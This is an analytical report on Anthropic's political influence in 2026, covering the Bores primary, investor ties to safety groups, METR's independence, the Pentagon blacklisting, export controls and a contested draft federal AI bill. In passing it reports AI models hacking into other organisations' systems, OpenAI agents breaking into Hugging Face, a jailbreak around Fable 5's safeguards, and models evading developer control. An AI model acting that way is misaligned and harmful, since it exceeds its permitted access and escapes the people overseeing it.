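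Bores answered, "This isn't one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another," and listed teachers, tech workers and progressive activists among his supporters. He did not criticise Anthropic in that statement or deny that people connected to it were helping him. Nguyen reports that his campaign carefully avoided discussing the Anthropic-aligned super PACs. The campaign could not legally coordinate messages with them, which may partly explain why it avoided the subject. Carson objected more directly to the idea that Public First was an Anthropic tool, but conceded that both sides had wealthy supporters.

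Some of Bores's allies thought the association was a problem. In June, labour unions and tech workers launched the Guardrails Alliance, which pledged $250,000 to support him. One of its founders, Shaunna Thomas, said it would not fight Leading the Future's money with "another set of billionaires". Green, an opponent of Leading the Future who also wanted Bores to win, told The American Prospect that Anthropic had more money but lacked "clean hands" to warn voters about what big AI companies wanted to do to their jobs and children.

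### Did the Anthropic connection cost Bores the election?

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher won by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. By then, groups supporting Bores had spent about $19 million, and Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him. Much of this money came from individuals, and Anthropic said its own money could not be used for this spending, so headlines that attributed all of it to Anthropic and OpenAI were wrong.

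Lasher used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" that he would not be taking his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He could say this more easily than Bores because no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores, so a voter who wanted AI regulation but disliked corporate money could vote for Lasher and give up very little. This is the best reason to think that the connection hurt Bores.

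The race was close enough that almost any of several other factors could have decided it. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was the expected winner, although a poll in May put him only two points ahead. AI may not have mattered much to voters. A national survey by Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance, and The New Yorker found Manhattan voters just as concerned about affordability, Israel and Trump as about AI. No published poll isolates the effect of the Anthropic accusation.

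Leading the Future's attacks also helped Bores. He was little known before them, but he was already one of the front-runners when he began buying his own advertising on 11 May. His campaign said that voters in its internal polling were more likely to support him after hearing negative information about him. Campaigns choose which polls to describe to reporters, but the Democratic strategist Lis Smith also called the attention "a gift". Bores had been most persuasive as a legislator whom AI billionaires were trying to crush, and it became harder to present him that way once his outside supporters had spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future.

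Before the election, Carson had said that Public First would "win either way" because Lasher was also good on AI. Afterwards he called the result a "tactical defeat". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thought Public First had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation. He also argued that the rival super PACs might never have appeared without Anthropic's work on state AI laws. If so, Anthropic had created opposition to its allies well before it donated to any of them. But Leading the Future objected to the laws themselves, and Bores had his own reasons for writing one.

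### The investors who also fund safety work

Anthropic has indirect ties to safety groups through investors such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Both invested in Anthropic early and were among the largest funders of effective altruism, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many safety organisations seek money from the same few donors. An opponent can therefore link Anthropic to a group that wants AI regulation through one of the company's investors, even if the group and the company have never dealt with each other.

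Moskovitz's money is easier to follow. Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, that would be worth:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.7 billion

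Moskovitz says that the Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". That answers the suspicion that he promotes fear of AI to make himself richer. But the foundation can give away more if Anthropic does well, so its grantees have an indirect financial interest in the company's success. That interest exists even if neither he nor they have done anything improper, and it would be sensible for them to disclose it.

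The next link is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker once known as Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the Moskovitz family's foundation, is Coefficient's founding partner but is legally separate from it. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that the Anthropic shares had not gone to Coefficient. Critics also point to a family tie. Coefficient co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

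Coefficient's online archive records $3.7 million in grants to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and says that donors have no control over what its journalists write. Kevin Bass, a Substack author, accused Tarbell of promoting "AI doom" to increase the value of Moskovitz's stake. Showing that would require evidence of what Coefficient asked for, such as a condition in a grant agreement or a message to an editor.

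The same standard applies to Encode. A grant from either of the early Anthropic investors would show that Encode and Anthropic shared a funder, not that Anthropic helped write Encode's bills. Bass's claims, as Protos reports them, concern METR and Tarbell and do not include a grant to Encode. The table separates documented links from those only alleged.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
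| Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Effective Altruism Forum post; Moskovitz's own statement about his shares | Documented for Moskovitz; reported for Tallinn |
| Moskovitz's foundation owns the shares | His statement; Good Ventures' latest tax filing does not name Anthropic | Stated by Moskovitz |
| Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell | Coefficient's grant archive | Documented |
| Moskovitz's money supports METR | Bass's post, which Protos did not verify | Alleged |
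| Investors tell grantees what to say | No instruction cited | Inferred |

### Coxon's resignation and the accusations against METR

The front-group charge spread quickly in September 2026. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to Erick Erickson's Townhall column, which Claude mostly wrote, Coxon's post drew 165 million views, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill within days to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI.

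In the column, Erickson treated Coxon's resignation as part of a campaign by Anthropic's investors. Erickson claimed that the first three accounts to amplify Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving. Erickson added that Coxon had accepted a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, that he had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, and that The Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before he posted. The timing suggests that Coxon spoke to a reporter in advance, as people who want publicity usually do, but not that Anthropic arranged the resignation.

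The claim about the first three accounts is also weak evidence of coordination, even if it is true, because people who run AI safety groups would probably share a warning like Coxon's quickly, whoever funded them. Erickson also cited Parker Thayer's sample of 3,500 reposting accounts, 76% of which were foreign. That figure means little without knowing what share of the accounts that repost a widely read English-language post are usually outside the United States.

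Coxon's warning was also bad publicity for Anthropic shortly before its planned share offering. Someone who believes the capture charge can reply that any alarm about AI helps the company, but then no public statement by a safety group could count against the charge, because both praise and criticism of Anthropic would count as evidence that its allies were working for it.

Amodei published his call for a joint slowdown, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators check safety practices and report incidents, with "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". He named METR as an example, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Anthropic had just announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

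Bass published his accusations against METR two days after the essay and called for a congressional investigation. His post drew nearly five million views. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) then repeated the New York Post's reports of personal connections. METR had separated from the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had once been Amodei's housemate and colleague. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had been close to the effective altruism movement at university. Sacks wrote the following Friday, "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

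The accusation had now moved from groups that wanted AI laws to an organisation that might help enforce them, which was a more serious problem for the coalition. Legislators can judge for themselves whether a campaigner's argument for a bill is good, even if the campaigner shares a funder with Anthropic. They cannot easily repeat an evaluator's work inside a company's offices, so the evaluator's independence matters more.

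METR's funding rules answer part of the charge. METR says it refuses money from Anthropic and other AI labs, and states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that identifies a company. It aims to have "broad and independent funders". Under these rules, an investor in Anthropic could still give METR money through a foundation, which is the link Bass alleged. METR had announced $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Protos doubled this to get $142 million in "annualized" commitments, but donors may not make new pledges at the same rate all year.

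METR does accept help in other forms. AI companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. METR had already acknowledged in an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it received computing credits and non-public access from labs. An evaluator needs some of this help to do its job, but it also depends on the company for continued access, and Anthropic decides whether to extend METR's eight-week agreement. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access seems a better reason for concern than a shared donor or a former housemate.

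METR's published work gives some evidence that it is willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that a survey the company had cited provided "little evidence about the overall level of risk". METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Publishing a finding that threatened a profitable release would be stronger evidence.

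### Did any group change how it raised money?

Anthropic made the clearest change in disclosure. It revealed the limit on its February gift only after a reporter asked, but it announced the limit with its July gift. Anthropic kept giving, and there is no public record of Public First Action refusing or returning its money. METR refused lab funding under an existing policy, not in response to Sacks.

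The Guardrails Alliance came closest to creating an alternative. Its founders wanted a political organisation for people worried about AI companies' influence on elections who did not want to rely on billionaires. But they were responding to the spending in the Bores race, which had more to do with Leading the Future and Anthropic's supporters than with anything Sacks wrote in October 2025. Their $250,000 was also small compared with the roughly $19 million that other groups spent on Bores.

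Public First Action disclosed more about how much it had raised than about who gave the money. When Transformer's reporter asked how much of its money it could spend on elections, its spokesman did not say. Carson defended the group's independence to Brown and colleagues by saying that non-governmental organisations had given the first $30 million, but the report of the interview does not name them. His defence would be weaker if those donors included foundations that own Anthropic shares, and if they did not, publishing their names would be a simple way to answer Leading the Future.

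## Did the government's actions against Anthropic lead advocates to defend it?

Far more organisations sided with Anthropic after the Defense Department blacklisted it in early 2026 than had done so in October 2025. They included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute. Most defended a principle, such as limits on surveillance or on the government's power to punish a contractor, and some also criticised the company. In June the government also cut off access to two of Anthropic's models, but it is unclear how advocates responded.

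### The dispute over military use

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025. Anthropic later told a court that in September the department insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human oversight.

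The disagreement became public in January 2026. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, and label the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to Hegseth's demands, Fortune (2026) reported. The deadline Hegseth had set passed the next day, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

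The department had traditionally reserved the supply-chain label for foreign companies suspected of espionage. In early March, it formally applied the label to Anthropic, which could force other contractors to stop using Claude (Toropin, 2026). Hegseth had implied that companies working with the military could not do business with Anthropic at all. Amodei replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

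The department had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance' in criticizing the government", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

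On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges held that the law applied to Anthropic's actions regardless of its motives. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

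Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By then Anthropic was losing its military business because of the delay. The department had said in September that it no longer used the company's products.

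### Who spoke up, and for what

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, praised Anthropic and OpenAI on the day of the deadline for opposing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human control. But he argued that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law (Future of Life Institute, *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum*, 2026). The institute's newsletter, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, called the limits a "bare minimum" and criticised Anthropic in the same issue for dropping a pledge from its safety policy.

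Tegmark was harsher in a TechCrunch interview, reposted as Powered by AI's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*. He argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all resisted binding regulation and now had few rules to protect them. This is nearly the reverse of the capture charge, because Tegmark thought Anthropic had helped prevent laws that would have benefited it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation defended the company more directly, but still on grounds that would apply to any American firm. In *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*, Rocco quotes Morgan Plummer, the group's vice president of policy, as saying that Congress wrote these powers to keep out foreign adversaries, "not to punish American companies for building safeguards into their technology".

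Plummer and Brad Carson, the group's president, also joined 33 others in writing to the congressional armed services committees on 5 March. The letter, published as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), called the designation a "category error". The signatories thought Congress should set the rules for military AI rather than leave them to a contract dispute. They included the former CIA director Michael Hayden, several retired admirals and the heads of Public Citizen, Demand Progress and the free-market R Street Institute. Samuel Hammond, who had defended Jack Clark's sincerity in October, also signed.

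Carson and another signatory, Chris Stewart, had founded Public First Action, which had accepted $20 million from Anthropic three weeks before the letter. The letter did not disclose this. It identified Carson by his post at Americans for Responsible Innovation and his former army post, and Stewart only as a former congressman. Nothing suggests that the money changed either man's opinion, and the other signatories make it hard to dismiss the letter as Anthropic's work. But anyone who already believed the front-group charge could cite the omission, which one more line under each name would have avoided.

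Robert Weissman, the co-president of Public Citizen, saw no conflict between objecting to the government's treatment of Anthropic and asking a court to restrain the company. He signed the letter in March, and his organisation joined the lawsuit against Anthropic in November.

Civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic in court. EFF, the free-speech group FIRE and the libertarian Cato Institute told Judge Lin that the Pentagon was violating the First Amendment by punishing the company for what it said and for its choices about what Claude would say. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026) found in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* that most of the briefs supported the company. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups filed one that did not. They argued that the military's use of Claude was illegal and accused the Pentagon and Anthropic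 of jointly committing war crimes in Iran.

The table sorts the main responses by what people were defending.

| Who | Main argument | What they defended |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Congress should prohibit these uses of AI | A principle, with praise for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | The label exists for foreign adversaries | Lawful process |
| FIRE, EFF and Cato | The government may not punish or compel speech | Free speech, and Anthropic's legal case |
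| ACLU and Center for Democracy & Technology | The department retaliated for advocacy, and mass surveillance is dangerous | Free speech and limits on surveillance |
| Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees | AI is not reliable enough for autonomous killing | Anthropic's two limits |
| Catholic theologians and ethicists | Anthropic took a "principled ethical stance" | Anthropic itself, on this issue |
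| Microsoft and technology trade groups | The label disrupts government contracting | Predictable business rules |
| Access Now and allies | The military's use of Claude is unlawful | Neither side |

Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI are missing from the table. Neither signed the March letter, and neither seems to have commented publicly on the dispute. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists everyone who had filed a supporting brief in the Washington case by 22 April, and neither group is on the list. But the list also omits the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had both spoken out elsewhere, so it cannot show where Scott Wiener or Alex Bores stood.

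### The response in Congress

Democrats quickly criticised the department. Senator Chris Coons called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" and warned that the designation would harm innovation, in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). A letter released by the Office of Senator Markey described the limits as "baseline guardrails" and the threats as "outrageous". Whitesides (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Hegseth about privacy, the precedent and Congress's right to oversee the military. These statements are weak evidence of loyalty to Anthropic, because Democrats had many reasons to criticise Hegseth regardless of their view of the company.

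Congressional Republicans were "staying out" of Trump's feud with Anthropic, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, though some worried that the feud would make the American AI industry less competitive. The signatories of the March letter, however, wrote that members of both parties had expressed concern about the Pentagon's demands. Both accounts could be right, since a Republican might object to domestic surveillance in general but not want to defend a company that the president had personally attacked.

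### The June export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

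Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, which made it hard for outsiders to judge Anthropic's account.

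Anthropic objected more to the process than to the government's power to block releases. It said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). This counts a little against the capture charge, since Anthropic endorsed that power while an order was keeping its own newest models off the market. But a company that expected more such orders would also have a selfish reason to want clear rules for them.

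The order was more awkward for safety groups than the military dispute. Many of them wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous release, so they could hardly object in principle when it did. They could object that the order was secret and that little evidence for it had been published, or argue that it proved the need for a proper regulator. It is unclear whether they took either position.

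Some of Anthropic's defenders filed briefs while the models were offline. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance filed one in California on 16 June, and FIRE (2026) and its partners filed another the next day. Both were about the Pentagon's blacklisting, so they don't show how anyone responded to the export controls.

### Does government power explain the difference?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of having too much influence over government, whereas in 2026 the government was using its power against the company. If this difference explains who spoke up, Anthropic's new defenders should include people with no sympathy for AI regulation, and their arguments should apply equally to any other company.

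Several objections to the government's actions did not depend on whether Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI. Cato had strong reason to oppose compelled speech, even though it had little reason to defend a campaign for state AI laws. Hwang and Roland (2026), in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, accepted that the department had substantial power over supply-chain risks but argued that it had not followed the procedures Congress required. TechNet and three other trade groups, which together represent much of the technology sector, warned about the effect on government contracting.

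The explanation fits the safety groups less well. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, so it would probably have praised any company that refused to supply them. Access Now and its allies also don't fit the explanation, because they opposed the Pentagon's conduct but still would not support Anthropic. Advocates' responses depended on the subject of the dispute as well as on who held the power.

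The two episodes also differed in more ordinary ways. Sacks wrote posts on X, whereas Hegseth imposed a penalty that threatened Anthropic's business and affected its customers. A lawsuit also gives outside organisations a formal occasion, with deadlines, to state their views, which a post does not. Defending Anthropic was also safer in March. A safety group that did so in October would have been almost alone in defending the company it supposedly worked for, but by March retired admirals and libertarians were defending Anthropic too.

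The June order could help separate these explanations because it involved government power but not surveillance or weapons. If the same civil-liberties and business groups objected to it while safety groups held back, government power would explain the civil-liberties and business groups' responses, and the subject of the dispute would explain the safety groups' responses.

### Did anyone connect these actions to the capture charge?

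There seems to be no record of an official justifying either action by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. The timing also does not suggest that the charge started the military dispute. Anthropic says the department was already demanding "all lawful uses" in September 2025, the month before Sacks's post.

Officials did repeat Sacks's other complaint, about politics. In January 2026 Hegseth denounced "woke AI" when he announced that the military would use xAI's Grok, and reporters took this as a reference to Anthropic. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety, which Sacks had also attacked. In a passage that EFF quotes, Judge Lin made the narrower finding that the government had punished Anthropic for "bringing public scrutiny to the government’s contracting position".

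Commentators came closer to addressing the regulatory-capture charge when they discussed Anthropic's warnings about AI. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) argued that Anthropic had helped persuade people that frontier AI was too powerful to spread freely, and that the government was now using the same reasoning to say that a private company should not control it. Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank asked the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's statements about the threats from frontier AI. Sacks had dismissed such warnings as fear-mongering, but they help the Pentagon's case only if a judge takes them at least partly seriously.

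## Why did several safety advocates turn against Anthropic in autumn 2026?

The main cause was a draft federal bill that Anthropic was showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden much of SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, and several advocates thought it offered too little in return. Anthropic had already lost some goodwill in February, when it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In November a much wider group, including people who want AI to advance faster, signed a statement calling the company unsafe.

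### The promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the protections the policy required. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, this could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment from the third version of the policy. It now promised to consider a delay only if it was ahead of its competitors and judged that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised public risk reports every three to six months, outside review in some circumstances, and safety efforts at least equal to its competitors'. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine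 that the change was not a U-turn.

The argument is reasonable if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies more careful. But outsiders can hardly check the new promise, because Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead and whether continuing would be dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute criticised the change in its newsletter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Unlike the safety groups, she objected that the policy had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to ordinary failures of existing chatbots.

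Some critics already had no faith in Anthropic. The campaigner Holly Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, had called it "if not the most evil AI company, the most insidious" for spreading the idea that somebody could build superintelligence safely. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an earlier complaint that investors had too much influence over the company's governance. In the autumn, people who had worked with Anthropic, defended it or benefited from its supporters' money began to criticise it too. They included Nathan Calvin of Encode, Alex Bores and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

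### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic had told Congress what it wanted in a document called the Advanced AI Framework. The framework would require frontier developers to test their models, publish summaries of the results, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their models from theft, Quartz reported. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald.

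On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had turned these ideas into a draft bill and was quietly pitching it to lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the steps the draft would require before the government could stop a dangerous model. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on their findings. If the evaluators found an imminent risk listed in the bill, they would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

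The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Developers would instead follow federal rules on the same subjects and send incident reports to the Commerce Department.

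Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or against AI-powered fraud. This fairly describes the new emergency power, but the article went too far in concluding that the government could not regulate such a model at all. A company could still face lawsuits and prosecutions for harm below the threshold.

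### How the draft compared with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced on 23 July. It came from the part on catastrophic risk in their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June. They split the draft into 11 bills because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. According to the Institute for Law and AI, Trahan wrote that the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal bill.

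The table compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Some details come from the June draft, which the sponsors may have changed before July.

| Provision | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and public reports | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Size of catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same (June draft) |
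| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful autonomous action (June draft) |
| Evaluators | Must register, but need no licence | Need a licence, which the government can revoke |
| Who hires evaluators | The developer | The developer, every six months (June draft) |
| Incident reports | To the Commerce Department | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (June draft) |
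| Agency's power to write further rules | Almost none | Very strong |
| Stopping a model | Commerce must persuade a judge | Stronger emergency power |
| State laws | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides laws on how developers build models, for three years (June draft) |

The entries on rule-making and emergency powers follow the interpretation of Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Most of the June details come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and the reporting deadlines come from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

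Obernolte and Trahan had used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and they too expected developers to hire their own auditors, so these two features that alarmed people in October were not unique to Anthropic. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supported the FRONTIER Act, had asked for tools to make companies fix weaknesses early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

Licensing is a more important difference. Auditors who depend on a developer for work have a reason to be lenient. The risk of losing a government licence counters that, but Anthropic's draft did not include licensing.

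The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the end of November. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing that month and thought a combined bill might reach the floor in December. Then Democrats won majorities in both chambers. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her version is close to the federal floor that the Alliance for Secure AI had asked for in June.

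### What the critics objected to

Calvin said he had been "viscerally angry" at several points while reading Anthropic's draft. He accepted that it had some good parts, but thought passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than they already were.

Calvin was angriest about two provisions that worked together. Existing law let a state ask a state court to stop a developer from releasing a model that the state believed could cause a disaster. As he read the draft, states would lose that power and only the federal government could act. It would have to make a detailed case that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the court would not have to defer to the government's judgement. The court would also have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, but would have no matching instruction to consider what might happen without one. Nate Soares,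 the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the bill would make it harder for a court to block a dangerous AI.

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "without any overstatement, astonishingly bad". Bores argued that, by Anthropic's own standard, it should not have preempted any state law. In June the company had written that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the measures in its framework. Bores said the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He also asked how anyone could still think a June proposal sufficient after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

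When thezvi first condemned the draft, he admitted that he had not had time to read it in full and was relying on people who had. He objected as much to the timing as to the text. For months he had warned against a deal in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress, that would give up important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. Anthropic was now proposing such a deal. He inferred that the company was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

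Anthropic had good reason to fear the executive branch, because that year the government had blacklisted the company and forced it to take its newest models offline. Bullock defended the draft by arguing that broad rule-making and emergency powers would be the easiest for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them. The journalist Kelsey Piper also thought fear of the executive explained the bill, though she found that conclusion unfortunate. That fear plausibly explains the limits on federal power, but it does not explain why state courts should lose power too.

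Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had. He preferred some of its provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act, such as having auditors work with a company continuously and giving them better access to information, although he thought the access clause still raised constitutional problems. But he considered the bill weaker overall, at a time when he thought new bills should have been stronger. After reading Calvin's comments, he added that it was "kind of wild" to have no licensing, because auditors would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

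Political conditions had changed since June, so Anthropic could lose support without changing its position. thezvi conceded that a power to halt the internal use of a model, which Anthropic's draft included, would once have been a "complete non-starter". By October he expected Democrats to win at least the House, and Meta had taken back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm elections. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Advocates had little reason to accept a compromise in October if they expected to get better terms in January.

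### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted.

On preemption, Cimino said that any override of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft preserved state laws protecting children and whistleblowers, as well as state common law on liability. He promised to revise it to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. That partly meets Calvin's objection, but perhaps not fully. Calvin wanted states to keep the power to seek court orders to shut down a model, which is different from requiring a company to be able to do so. Cimino also said that some members of Congress would be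 reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation. This explains why Anthropic would offer some preemption, but not why it offered this much.

Cimino was less forthcoming about blocking models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace or chemical hazards, but also to guard against abuse. He agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used", but did not say which of the requirements Calvin had listed he would remove. He added that the government would keep its other national security powers and export controls, an important qualification after the June order.

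thezvi thought the comparison with workplace safety was wrong because an AI disaster might be irreversible. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down immediately and argue about it in court afterwards. He pointed out that in practice it already could, as the June order had shown, but only in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that had damaged relations with American allies.

Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the threshold figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures do match those in SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that developers must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to determine when a judge may stop a model, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. A threshold that is sensible for planning can be much too high for deciding when to intervene.

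thezvi gave the Hugging Face attack as an example of a serious incident that would have fallen below the threshold and that a company ought to have to report. Cimino's reply answers part of this, because he said the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. If so, the developer would have had to report the attack, even though the government could not have used it as a reason to suspend the model.

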